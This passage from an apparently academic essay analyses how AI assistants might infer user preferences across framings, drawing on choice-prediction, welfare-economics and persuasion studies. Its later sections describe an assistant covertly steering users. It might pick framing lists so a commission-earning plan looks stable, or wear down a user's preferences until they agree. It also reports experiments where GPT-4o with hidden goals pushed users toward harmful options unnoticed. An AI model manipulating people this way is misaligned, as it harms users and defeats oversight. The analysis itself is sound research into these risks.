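Prediction would avoid these problems. The assistant could simulate the retiree's answer to each version as though she had seen no other, and could repeat this any number of times without tiring her. But the results would depend on how accurately it simulated her.

Ellis and Huang tested how well AI agents predict individual choices. In early 2026, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then chose from 13 new but similar pairs. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the same participant's instructions, and asked both to predict the new choices. Real money depended on the agents' predictions, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

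| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen examples of a participant's choices were as useful as her instructions. Instructions the AI wrote from her choices did better than her own, which suggests people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Participants were also poor judges of which agent would serve them better. When one agent was more accurate, only 56 percent delegated to it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

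Predictions were worse for people who departed more often from expected utility theory. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory she should prefer the same prize in both. Each additional pattern of this kind reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the agent with written instructions and about 2.6 points for the agent with past choices.

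These patterns involve different lotteries, so they are not strictly framing effects. But if people who show them are also more sensitive to wording, an assistant's predictions would be least accurate for the users it most needed to probe.

No participant saw the same lotteries described in two ways, so the experiment did not test whether the agents could predict a change of mind caused by wording. A predictor can be accurate without representing framing effects. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard expected utility model to each participant's choices, and it predicted 75 percent of the new ones. The model depends only on the prizes and their probabilities, so it gives the same answer however someone words the question. An assistant that used it to simulate 100 versions of a question would find complete agreement for every user.

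A user's apparent preferences might also depend on which company's language model simulates her. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar overall results. But when a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different predictions, agents given both followed the instructions 67 percent of the time with Claude and 49 percent of the time with GPT-5.4.

### Predicting people in general

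The agent given no information about a participant predicted her choices correctly 65 percent of the time. Giving it 13 of her choices raised its accuracy by only 9 percentage points, so much of the agents' success came from general patterns in what people choose.

Abdel Haq and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether a language model can recover preferences about whole lives. They used 28 life stories, varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, and asked people which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Their main sample has 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs. The researchers collected its answers before publishing the study, so the model could not have learned the human results from it.

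Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly selected person about 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first, partly because it answered more consistently than people did. After accounting for random answers, the researchers estimate that it picked the majority's preferred life in 86 to 92 percent of pairs, with an uncertainty of about 12 percentage points.

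But they estimate that, on average, a fifth of people truly preferred the other life. A model that always knew the majority's preference would be wrong about those people every time, and repeating the question would not reveal the mistake. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then their answers to eight questions about their attitudes. Neither addition meaningfully improved its predictions. The researchers conclude that their study cannot establish whether a language model can reveal a particular person's preferences.

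So if an assistant simulated the retiree and the simulation chose the pension under every wording, that consistency might reflect only the model's picture of a typical retiree.

### Framing effects in the models themselves

Language models also respond to wording, sometimes more than people do. Wang and Zhang gave their two descriptions of the vote to 82 models, 20 times each. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials under the first description and 68.8 percent under the second. The descriptions treat a tie differently, but that seems too small a change to explain the result. The first description's explicit promise that anyone who chooses A will survive may explain part of it.

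Hwang and colleagues measured how much of this sensitivity is ordinary instability. Most of their versions were written to push a model away from its original decision, and they compared these with plain paraphrases that had no intended slant. The table gives the range of averages for three small open models:

| How the new version differed | Decisions that changed | Decisions that changed after a plain paraphrase |
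|---|---|---|
| It hinted at a particular value | 36.3 to 47.2% | 18.0 to 21.5% |
| It stressed immediate or distant consequences | 23.0 to 37.9% | 15.9 to 23.3% |
| It made the consequences more vivid | 8.6 to 17.4% | 11.3 to 18.5% |

Vivid language changed decisions no more often than a paraphrase did. Without that comparison, the researchers might have mistaken instability for an effect of vividness. They report similar patterns in larger models and closed commercial ones.

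If an assistant simulated its user with a model like these, it might report a conflict that came from the model rather than the user. Telling the model to be objective may not help. When Hwang and colleagues tried this, the share of decisions that changed rose from 22–32 percent to more than 50 percent in all three models. A method that steers the model toward its own stated values reduced the share to 13–21 percent. That could make a model's own decisions steadier, but a simulation of the retiree should follow her values, which may differ from the model's.

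A model can also be less sensitive to wording than people are. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that selects from fixed options and assigns each a probability, on a version of the disease problem. Jev selected the certain program in all 500 trials with the gain wording and in 485 of 500 with the loss wording. Nobody asked Jev to imitate a person, but an assistant that used Jev's selections to predict people's choices would miss nearly all of the framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman found.

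The loss wording raised the average probability that Jev gave to the gamble by about 34 percentage points, but usually did not make the gamble the more likely option. In a new problem of the same kind, the loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points, and Jev selected the certain option every time. An assistant should therefore record the probabilities as well as the selected option, and test its simulator on problems that are unlikely to appear in its training data.

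Order affects models as well. In another task, Jev chose between a program that eliminated one risk completely and a program that prevented more harm overall. It chose the program that prevented more harm 99.6 percent of the time when that program came last and 65.6 percent when it came first. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the two life stories affected its answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. Averaging over both orders would remove much of this bias from an estimate of which life people prefer, but it would not help an assistant predict whether order would sway the user herself.

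A simulation can also show preferences that the person doesn't have. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked language models to choose as a described user would. When the description changed from someone who likes risk to someone who avoids it, the models also changed which color of phone case they picked. They often did this even when the description said that the user had no preference about color, which is harder to justify than guessing when color isn't mentioned.

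Ren and colleagues tested five models on 477 constructed cases involving two pairs of unrelated traits; one pair was attitude to risk and taste in color. When the description said the user had no preference about a choice, changing the unrelated trait moved the probability of that choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the description gave a definite preference, a shift this large occurred in at most 3.6 percent of cases. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference, so asking them whether the user had one would not have exposed the problem.

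This error could be worse for a probe than an unstable answer. Suppose a user likes risk and doesn't care what color her phone case is. If the simulator associates risk with bright colors, it may pick the orange case under every wording. The assistant would then report a settled preference that she doesn't have, and testing more framings would make the result look more reliable.

The versions a model writes can have the same weaknesses. If the retiree first describes the single payment as "finally getting my money", the model may carry that slant into every version, and she may choose the payment every time because none of them offered a different view. A second model could check the versions but might miss the same problems. The assistant could instead write some versions from only the list of facts, without her description of the choice, and have a person check a sample.

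Simulation may be more useful for choosing questions than for answering them. The assistant could simulate 100 versions of the question, find the two or three most likely to change the retiree's choice, and ask her only those, starting with the one that most favors the option it expects her to reject. A bad prediction would then waste a question but wouldn't attribute to her a choice she never made, though the assistant could still miss a wording that would have changed her mind. Her answers would also show whether the simulator can predict when she will switch, which none of these experiments measured.

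## What should the assistant do where the framings disagree?

Under the proposal, an assistant treats a conflict between framings as unsettled, but it still has to do something.

Suppose a user has won a competition and can pick one of three trips: hiking in the mountains (A), a spa hotel (B) or a seaside town (C). The assistant can describe each trip with its activities first or with its accommodation first, and the facts are the same either way. Under each framing, it finds out how much cash she would consider exactly as good as each trip. The amounts are in hundreds of dollars:

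| Trip | Activities first | Accommodation first | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hiking) | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B (spa) | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 4 |
| C (seaside) | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |

She would choose the hike from the three trips if she read about activities first, and the spa if she read about accommodation first. Her ranking of every pair of trips reverses between the two framings, so P* doesn't rank any trip above another.

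### Doing nothing, or making her choose

The assistant can safely wait for the user to sort out what she wants if the prize never expires. But suppose the organizer sends $300 to any winner who has not replied by Friday. She values every trip at $400 or more under both framings, so P* ranks all three trips above the cash. If the assistant stayed silent because it couldn't tell which trip she wants, she would get the cash instead of a trip.

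Suppose instead that the organizer books the spa for winners who don't reply. P* ranks nothing above the spa, so nobody can use P* to show that she was badly served. But if she doesn't reply, the organizer has made the decision for her.

The assistant could also insist that she choose. This works well when a conflict comes from a pre-ticked box, because the assistant can remove the tick. It doesn't resolve a conflict that comes from the order of the facts, because the assistant decides what she reads first, and that determines whether she picks the hike or the spa.

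### Weighing the framings against each other

The economists Naik and Reck (2024) study a similar problem for governments in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Their planner wants to do what is best for a person but does not know which framing reveals her true preferences. They assume that the person has a true ranking of the options, chooses consistently within each framing, and follows her true ranking under at least one framing.

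If these assumptions hold, an option that ranks higher under every framing must really be better, so the planner can safely follow P* where it applies. The assumptions exclude the shopper who never notices the coffee, whose choices made P* rank tea above coffee by mistake.

Where P* is silent, the planner has to trade a gain under one framing against a loss under another. Naik and Reck point out that economists already do this when a policy helps some people and hurts others, and they adapt the same mathematics. The simplest version gives each framing a weight and adds up the results:

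w(x) = ψ₁u₁(x) + ψ₂u₂(x) + …

Here u₁(x) is how good option x is for the person if the first framing is the right one, and ψ₁ is the weight on that framing. The weights add up to 1. A planner can read them as probabilities that each framing is the right one, or as her own judgments of how much each should count.

With equal weights, the assistant picks the hike, which averages $700. It would switch to the spa if the activities framing had less than about 45 percent of the weight. It would never pick the seaside town, because the hike beats it when that framing has more than 40 percent of the weight, and the spa beats it when the framing has less than 50 percent.

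Equal weighting is less impartial than it looks because the result depends on how someone counts the framings. If the assistant wrote three versions that put accommodation first and one that put activities first, and weighted all four equally, the spa would win with an average of $775. Naik and Reck do not recommend equal weights in general, because there is no definite number of framings, as there is of people.

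Naik and Reck make an exception for dates. Someone might give full weight to spending on the day she is asked and 70 percent to spending on any other day, on top of ordinary discounting. If the planner gives her views on three dates equal weight, spending on each date counts fully once and at 70 percent twice, for the same total of 2.4. The extra weight on the present therefore cancels out, leaving only the ordinary discounting. This supports judging her by her long-term plans without calling her impatience a mistake. The argument holds only if her impatience stays constant and she has preferences about past spending, which they admit is philosophically confusing.

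Researchers have tried to use data to determine how much weight each framing should get. They can look at people who seem immune to the framing, as Goldin and Reck did with consistent choosers, or ask people how much they would pay to receive a nudge. Naik and Reck conclude that all such methods rest on value judgments that nobody can test.

### Guarding against the worst case

An average doesn't show how much the framings disagree. The hike's value differs by $600 between the two framings, while the seaside town's differs by only $100. A cautious planner might accept a slightly lower average to avoid a trip that could be worth $400.

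Naik and Reck model this caution in two ways. In the first, which they call paternalistic risk aversion, the planner has definite weights but counts each further dollar for less than the one before. She applies a curve ω to each value before averaging, and the result is approximately

w(x) ≈ ω(m) + ½ω″(m)·V,

where m is the average value of x across framings and V is the variance. Because the curve flattens, ω″ is negative and disagreement counts against an option. If the curve is a logarithm and the weights are equal, the hike is as good as a certain $632, the spa $600 and the seaside town $648. The assistant would then pick the seaside town.

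In the second, the planner does not know the right weights and considers a range of them. She values each option using the weights in that range that make it look worst, then picks the option with the highest value. This is called ambiguity aversion. If the weight on the activities framing could be anything from 45 to 55 percent, the hike still wins. If the range is wider than 40 to 60 percent, the seaside town wins. If any weight is possible, she values each trip at its lowest, and the seaside town wins with $600 against $400 for the others.

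She would not pick the seaside town from the full menu under either framing. It may still be a good recommendation, because she prefers it to the spa under the activities framing and to the hike under the accommodation framing, and some people would be glad to know of a good second choice under both framings. However, an assistant that books it is applying its own view of how cautious to be on her behalf and can't claim to be carrying out her choice.

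### What the money scale assumes

P* requires only a person's ranking of the options under each framing. The weighted and worst-case rules also compare amounts across framings, so they require a common scale. In the example, both rules count $900 under the accommodation framing as more than $700 under the activities framing.

Naik and Reck set out three conditions that would justify this. First, at some starting point, such as having no trip and no prize money, the user must be equally well off whichever framing is right. Second, any sum of money added at that point must benefit her equally under every framing. Third, more money must always be better for her. The last condition could fail if, for example, an addiction led her to spend the money on something that another framing shows to be harmful.

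Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the accommodation framing is the right one. The values in that column double, to 8 for the hike, 18 for the spa and 12 for the seaside town. The assistant would now choose the spa with equal weights and the hike under the worst-case rule. Yet she would make the same choices as before and name the same cash amounts, so the assistant can't tell from her answers which scale is correct.

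Economists have the same difficulty when they compare one person's gain with another's loss, and Naik and Reck do not claim to have solved it. They find a common scale most plausible when, in some situations, a person values money the same under each framing. The two descriptions of the trips may meet this condition, since neither mentions money. A common scale would be harder to defend for a retiree who values a lump sum differently after someone reminds her of her children's inheritance.

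The model also assumes that one framing is right. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) shares Infante and colleagues' doubt that people have a stable ranking to recover. Naik and Reck respond to such doubts by arguing that a planner can assume a true ranking exists without claiming to know it, and can then at least work out where disagreements come from.

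### When to make people choose

The model's result for defaults is more definite. The apparent burden of changing a pension contribution may be real, because the form takes time and effort, or it may reflect a bias such as procrastination. Naik and Reck treat these as two possible views of an employee's welfare, one that counts the burden and one that doesn't.

If the planner knows the employee's ideal rate, she should make it the default. The employee gets the right rate and doesn't have to fill in a form, so this is best on both views. If the planner doesn't know the ideal rate, she can either set the default near the average ideal so that most people can keep it, or set an extreme default that nearly everyone will reject, which forces them to choose for themselves.

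Suppose a rate 1 percentage point from an employee's ideal costs her $15, and the loss grows with the square of the distance, so 2 points cost her $60. If she changes the default only when it is more than 2 points off, she acts as though changing it costs $60. If the ideals of the employees who keep the default are spread evenly within 2 points of it, those employees lose $20 on average. An extreme default would save them that $20 by making them choose their own rate, but each would bear whatever part of the $60 is a real cost.

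A planner who gives 20 percent weight to the view that the cost is real would count it as $12 and make people choose. If she thinks any weight up to 40 percent is reasonable and guards against the worst case, she counts it as $24 and prefers the default that most people can keep. Naik and Reck prove more generally, for a simple model in which ideal rates follow a bell curve, that enough doubt about the weight can turn a planner against forcing a choice but never toward it.

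An assistant faces the same question whenever it decides whether to interrupt its user. If it has a good idea of what she wants and she can easily change the result, then under the model, it is better to set up what she seems to want and leave her alone. But the model assumes that people who choose actively choose well. That assumption is doubtful in the case of the trips, where the user chooses actively under both framings and gives different answers.

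### The ranking closest to her choices

Another approach avoids comparing dollars across framings. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking that comes closest to all of a person's choices. For each choice, they count how many of the available options the ranking puts above the one she picked. They add up these counts and select the ranking with the lowest total, which they call the swaps index.

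Suppose the user chooses once from each pair of trips and once from all three, under both framings. The ranking A, B, C has a total of 4:

- Under the activities framing, she takes C over B, which adds 1.
- Under the accommodation framing, she takes B over A, C over A, and B from all three trips, and each of these adds 1.

The ranking B, A, C also has a total of 4. The rankings that match one framing exactly have totals of 5, and any ranking with C at the top has a total of 6. So the method ties the hike and the spa for first and puts the seaside town last, although the seaside town wins under the worst-case rule.

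*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* contrasts the swaps index with earlier measures, such as the number of times a person breaks a consistency rule or the largest set of her choices that are consistent with one another. The swaps index treats inconsistency as a loss of welfare, because it counts the better options she passed up. But it counts each of these options as 1, whether she would have gained $50 or $5,000 from it.

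Under this method, a single unusual framing can't block a result as it can under P*. But the result depends on how often each framing occurs. If 60 percent of the user's choices came from the activities framing, the hike would win outright. A travel company that always showed its activities first could therefore produce a clear answer without learning anything more about what she wants.

Apesteguia and Ballester show that the closest ranking matches the true one in a large class of models of imperfect choice. Lu and Netzer extended the method to ordinary consumer spending and found that this holds under a condition that only some of the models they considered satisfy. An assistant would need evidence that errors are rare or scattered enough for the user's most common choices to be a good guide. It can't assume this when a framing pushes her the same way every time.

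### Showing her the framings

All of these rules choose an answer for the user. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue in *The view from Manywhere* (2023) that an outside expert should not look for one correct framing. Their example is a person deciding whether to order a large dessert that he will enjoy but that will make him sleepy in the afternoon. His choice depends on his mood, what his colleagues order and whether he can see the dessert.

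An economist who tries to work out what a diner would choose if framing had no influence on him is taking what critics call the view from nowhere. They doubt that anyone can do this, because a cake on a buffet has to be somewhere. The economist may decide that the diner chooses properly when the cake is at the back, simply because she thinks he ought to skip dessert. Someone could argue just as well that he really wants the cake and that having to reach for it embarrasses him.

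Sugden accepts whatever the person wants at the moment, an approach called the view from somewhere. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that the person might be unhappy to learn what had influenced him. In their alternative, the view from manywhere, he should be able to imagine the choice from several of the positions he might be in, then decide for himself. He does not have to consider every possible position, since nobody could.

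They turn this into a criterion of self-determination. Let M be the set of features that influence a person's choice and K the set of features he knows about. One situation is better than another if its hidden influences, the features in M but not in K, are a proper subset of the other's. If the only hidden influence on the diner is the position of the cake, telling him about it improves his situation, whether or not he then orders the cake. He may even decide to use the position as a convenient rule for a choice he finds difficult.

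For the trips, an assistant could tell her, "You prefer the hike when you read about activities first and the spa when you read about accommodation first." This requires no weights or common scale, and it gives her information she could not easily get alone. It also fits the third step of the proposal, since the assistant reports the conflict without choosing a side.

The criterion cannot compare situations in which different influences are hidden. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev give the example of two anti-obesity campaigns, one about the addictive power of sugar and the other about marketing. Each reveals an influence that the other leaves hidden, so the criterion does not rank them. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest telling people first about the features that affect their choices most, which would also avoid overwhelming them. An assistant could do this by reporting the two or three framings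 that changed the user's choice and leaving out the many that didn't.

The criterion also assumes that the expert knows exactly what influences the person, and it doesn't specify which option to pick if he remains undecided. In a later paper, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) observe that economists disagree about how to infer welfare from such choices, and they ask theorists to state the values behind their methods. An assistant that adopts one of the other rules could likewise tell the user that it is averaging, or being cautious, and why.

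### Can an AI help people reach their considered judgment?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that a nudge pushes everyone in the same direction, even though some people nudged to save more may need the money to avoid eviction. They want algorithms to act instead as "thought partners" that help each person work out the right direction for herself.

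Their goal is reflective equilibrium, a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They use it to mean what a person would choose if she had carefully considered all the information available at the time. They care about which choice she reaches, not how she reaches it, so the algorithm may do much of the thinking. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, by contrast, care that the person has been able to compare the different views herself.

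Ludwig and colleagues' main example is Save More Tomorrow, a savings program in which a human consultant discussed retirement plans with employees. Most of the employees, 286 of 315, wanted the help, but they did not all need the same advice. Among those who met the consultant, 28 percent raised their savings immediately, 56 percent agreed to start at their next pay rise, and 16 percent did not raise them.

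The evidence about AI is much thinner. Ludwig and colleagues had a language model rewrite a confusing court summons and summarize the terms of two credit cards. The results are clearer than the originals, but they do not report testing them on anyone. Human researchers had earlier redesigned the summons and reduced missed court dates by 7 percentage points, so clearer explanations can help. But information can help people who miss court because they misread a form, whereas the user in our case already understands all three trips.

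Ludwig and colleagues also describe a study in which 85 percent of students would spend the last of a research budget to finish a plane after a competitor had built a better and cheaper one. When the earlier investment wasn't mentioned, most would not spend the money. GPT-4o's advice was to ignore the money already spent. Ludwig and colleagues ask whether 85 percent would still invest after reading this advice, but don't test this. In a randomized trial they cite, training that included a computer simulator reduced Chicago police officers' use of non-lethal force by 23 percent. This is evidence that practice can change decisions, but it doesn't show whether the training brought officers closer to their own considered judgment.

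### Reflection can be framed too

Any discussion of the options also frames them. The consultant in Save More Tomorrow found that most employees did nothing if he showed them the computer's recommendation, which was usually to save as much as the plan allowed. So he first asked how much they were willing to save, and limited the recommended increase to 5 percentage points unless they volunteered for more. This was probably wise, but the employees were reflecting on a figure he had already adjusted to make them more likely to accept it.

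Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, discuss the related criticism that a nudge can change the preferences by which someone later judges it. An assistant that helps its user reflect could do the same. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev accept that the way people form preferences depends on where they start, and that others may suspect a theorist of teaching only the preferences she approves of. In the experiments on revision, too, people's final answers may have depended partly on how researchers pointed out the conflict.

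Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking for reflective equilibrium by showing a small random sample of users new framings and persuasive suggestions. If the users' decisions don't change, the researchers might in some circumstances conclude that the users have reached equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues call this measure "imperfect". A user whom the assistant has firmly persuaded to choose the spa would pass as easily as one who has thought the choice through.

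A better check would also vary the conversation. The assistant could randomly start half its users with activities and half with accommodation, then let both groups see everything and ask whatever they like. If the two groups choose the trips in different proportions, the opening is still influencing the result. Similar proportions would be reassuring, although the opening could still have swayed individuals in opposite directions.

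The trips show roughly how reliable reflection has to be. Suppose, as in Naik and Reck's model, that one of the two framings is right and each is equally likely to be. If the assistant books the hike immediately, the user gets $700 on average. If reflection always leads her to the favorite under the right framing, she gets $1,000 or $900, for an average of $950. If it leads her to the hike or the spa at random, she gets $675 on average, slightly less than if the assistant had booked the hike immediately.

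Reflection is therefore better than booking the hike as long as it leads her to the right trip more than about 55 percent of the time. Even a conversation that the assistant has partly framed may meet that threshold. But if she has no true ranking and forms one as she talks, nobody can say how often the conversation leads her to the right trip. The argument for reflection is then that she, rather than the assistant, makes the decision after seeing both sides.

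### When she cannot decide in time

Reflection also takes time. If waiting cost her $100, for example because cheap flights were selling out, reflection would have to lead her to the right trip about 73 percent of the time to be worth it. Reflection may still be worthwhile for a complicated decision about health or money, but a long conversation about two similar hotels would be hard to justify.

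Some decisions, like Petrov's, cannot wait. Suppose it is Friday evening, the user's phone is off, and she has authorized the assistant to act for her. If it does nothing, she gets $300. Any of the trips is better than the $300 by her own choices under both framings, so the assistant should book one, even though it can't tell which she wants most. She could have told it in advance to play safe or to take a chance. Her answer might have depended on how it asked, but following it is still better than leaving her with the cash.

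If the assistant has no such instruction, it should look for a booking she can cancel. That prevents the loss and keeps the other trips open, so she can still compare the two descriptions when she turns her phone back on. But she might then keep the booking only because it is the default, so the assistant should tell her it picked the trip to meet the deadline, and ask her again.

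## Would deferring only to stable choices stop the assistant from steering?

Suppose a user is choosing between two health insurance plans, A and B, and her assistant's developer earns a commission on B. If the assistant only has to do what she says, it can search for a description of the plans that makes her say B. Deferring only to choices that stay the same across framings is meant to prevent this.

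### What the rule prevents

The argument for the proposal is that if a user would choose A under every framing on an admitted list, she will choose A whichever of those framings the assistant shows her. In Bernheim and Rangel's notation, if C(X, d) = {A} for every admitted framing d, then changing d does not change C(X, d). Even an assistant that aims to get her to choose B and can predict her every reply cannot steer her to B as long as it keeps to the list.

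This standard can be applied without knowing what the assistant is trying to do, because an outsider can check whether the user's choices agree by asking her the questions again. Christiano's rule against choosing a text by its predicted effect, by contrast, concerns the AI's reasoning, which an outsider may be unable to inspect.

The protection holds only under the conditions of the test. When she makes the final decision, the assistant must use a framing from the list, offer the same plans and give her the same facts, and she must still want what she wanted when it asked. If the assistant leaves out a third plan, or tells her something new about A the day before she signs, her earlier answers may no longer predict what she will do.

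### Twenty framings

Now suppose there are 20 ways to present the plans, and she would choose A under 15 of them and B under the other five. Whether her choice counts as stable depends on which of these presentations are on the list to be tested. The example is invented, and nobody appears to have run such a test with a real assistant.

| Framings on the list | What the assistant can report |
|---|---|
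| Only some or all of the 15 that lead to A | "A is stable" |
| Only some or all of the five that lead to B | "B is stable" |
| At least one of each | "Ambiguous" |

Each report is accurate for its list. But 20 framings can be combined into 1,048,575 different lists, of which 32,767 make A look stable, 31 make B look stable, and the remaining 97 percent produce a conflict. An assistant could steer toward B by using any one of those 31 lists.

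Bernheim's standard of evidence for discarding choices would make it hard for an assistant to discard 15 framings openly. But an assistant that writes its own framings can write only the five that lead to B, which leaves it nothing to discard. Bernheim's safeguard of making every exclusion explicit wouldn't reveal the framings it never wrote.

Testing choices against every framing anyone suggests would prevent this, but it would leave the assistant little to defer to. Nearly all of the returning Cornell students made conflicting choices across just seven framings. So someone has to narrow the list, and whoever does can decide whether the user's choice counts as stable, and sometimes which option counts as the stable one.

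### Taking the list away from the assistant

An insurance regulator could publish ten standard ways to present a plan before the assistant ever meets the user. The assistant could then no longer fit the list to her weaknesses, and critics could examine the list and propose changes. This would help, but the regulator would then have the power that the assistant had. If all ten versions open with the monthly premium and B is the cheaper plan, choosing B may look stable for many people who would have hesitated if they had read about hospital costs first. Insurers would have a reason to lobby over the wording, as the credit card industry did over surcharges and discounts. A regulator also can't write a list for every decision people bring to an assistant.

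If framings are drawn at random, nobody chooses which ones are used. With three of the 20 framings, there is a 40 percent chance that all lead to A, a 1 percent chance that all lead to B, and a 59 percent chance that they conflict. With ten, the chance that A looks stable falls below 2 percent, and B can't look stable because only five framings lead to it. So chance and the number of framings drawn determine whether the assistant defers to her or treats the matter as open.

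The draw also has to happen only once and be recorded. An assistant that could repeat a draw of three in private would get three framings that lead to B after 114 attempts on average. A random draw from a biased pool is also biased. If the assistant first adds 80 new versions that all lead to B, a single random draw of three from the 100 will make B look stable 61 percent of the time. Random selection therefore works best when someone else writes the pool and near-copies are limited.

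### Deciding the unsettled cases

An assistant that can't make B look stable might still be able to make the choice look ambiguous. Adding a single framing that leads to B to the 15 that lead to A is enough. If the assistant may use its own judgment in ambiguous cases, it can then recommend B, and nobody can use P* to object because P* no longer ranks A above B.

An assistant with discretion over unsettled choices has a reason to look for conflicts between framings. A fixed fallback doesn't remove this incentive. If the rule is to renew last year's plan whenever the framings disagree, an assistant that favors last year's insurer needs to find only one disagreement to get that result.

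If the assistant shows the user both framings and lets her decide, it has less power to steer her, but it still chooses which two of the 20 framings she sees and what to say while she thinks. The regulator could set rules for these choices too, for example by requiring the assistant to show one randomly drawn framing of each kind and to answer only the questions she asks.

### Changing the person until her choices agree

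So far the assistant has varied the list, but it could also steer by changing the user. Suppose a developer gave an assistant one point for every decision on which a user's answers agree. No developer is known to have done this, so this is a conjecture about incentives. An assistant that tested the insurance choice honestly would find a conflict and earn nothing, but it would earn the point if it first spent a week praising plan A until the five awkward framings no longer put her off. Her choice of A would then be stable, so the later test result would be correct.

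The assistant could manufacture this kind of stability even if the developer had no interest in which plan she took. It would tend to push her toward A because five answers are usually easier to change than 15. It might also teach her a crude rule, such as always taking the lower premium, which would make her answers consistent but no better informed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar incentive. It extends a standard model of an AI system choosing actions over time so that the person's way of evaluating those actions can change, including as a result of the actions. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores 100. Over three or more steps, a system that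 maximizes the total score, with each exposure scored by Bob's views at the time, will always convert him.

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time come close to pursuing this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Their analysis doesn't cover a reward for stability, but the same mechanism applies. If a system gets more reward when the user is in one state of mind than another, and it can influence the user's state of mind, it has an incentive to produce the one that brings more reward.

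### How far AI systems can move people

An assistant could manufacture stable choices only if it could change what people choose. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, using 233 people and the language model GPT-4o. Each participant played an imaginary user in three situations, which were either purchases, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product with signs of a scam, one over budget, and one with hidden subscription costs.

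The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants. Participants rated all four options, talked with their assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first assistant was supposed to help. The second had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option. The instructions offered it 100 points for success, 50 for steering the user to another harmful option, and none for the good one. The third had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

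| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the good option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for two of the purchase results, 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent for the one with a hidden goal. With either set of figures, the hidden goal raised harmful switches by more than 25 percentage points. The list of tactics did not increase this effect, so a developer would not need expertise in persuasion to produce it.

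Most participants also did not notice the steering. In the purchase situations, 87 percent of those who talked to the assistant with a hidden goal considered it helpful, and 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Users' impression that an assistant is acting in their interest is therefore poor evidence that it is.

These participants had no money at stake and were choosing for an imaginary person, so their views may have been easier to change than a real buyer's. The assistants also knew the participants' personality traits, and the one with a list of tactics sometimes invented facts. The results show what a dishonest assistant can do with all its tactics combined, and framing is only one of them.

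*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in people's own political views across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best could win £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them.

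| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to. AI also influenced behavior. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

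The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could say. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

This matters for the proposal because a test across framings holds the facts constant. An assistant could tell the user 30 true things in favor of plan A and three in favor of plan B, then test her choice under every wording the regulator requires. She might well choose the same plan each time, and the test would not detect that she had heard a one-sided case. Neither experiment checked whether people's new views were stable across framings, so how often this would happen is unknown.

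### Comparing her with her earlier self

One defense is to record her answers before the assistant starts to influence her. If she chose A under 15 of 20 framings in January and under all 20 in March, something changed her answers to the other five, but the record can't show what. The assistant may have worn her down, or she may have learned that B doesn't cover her medicine.

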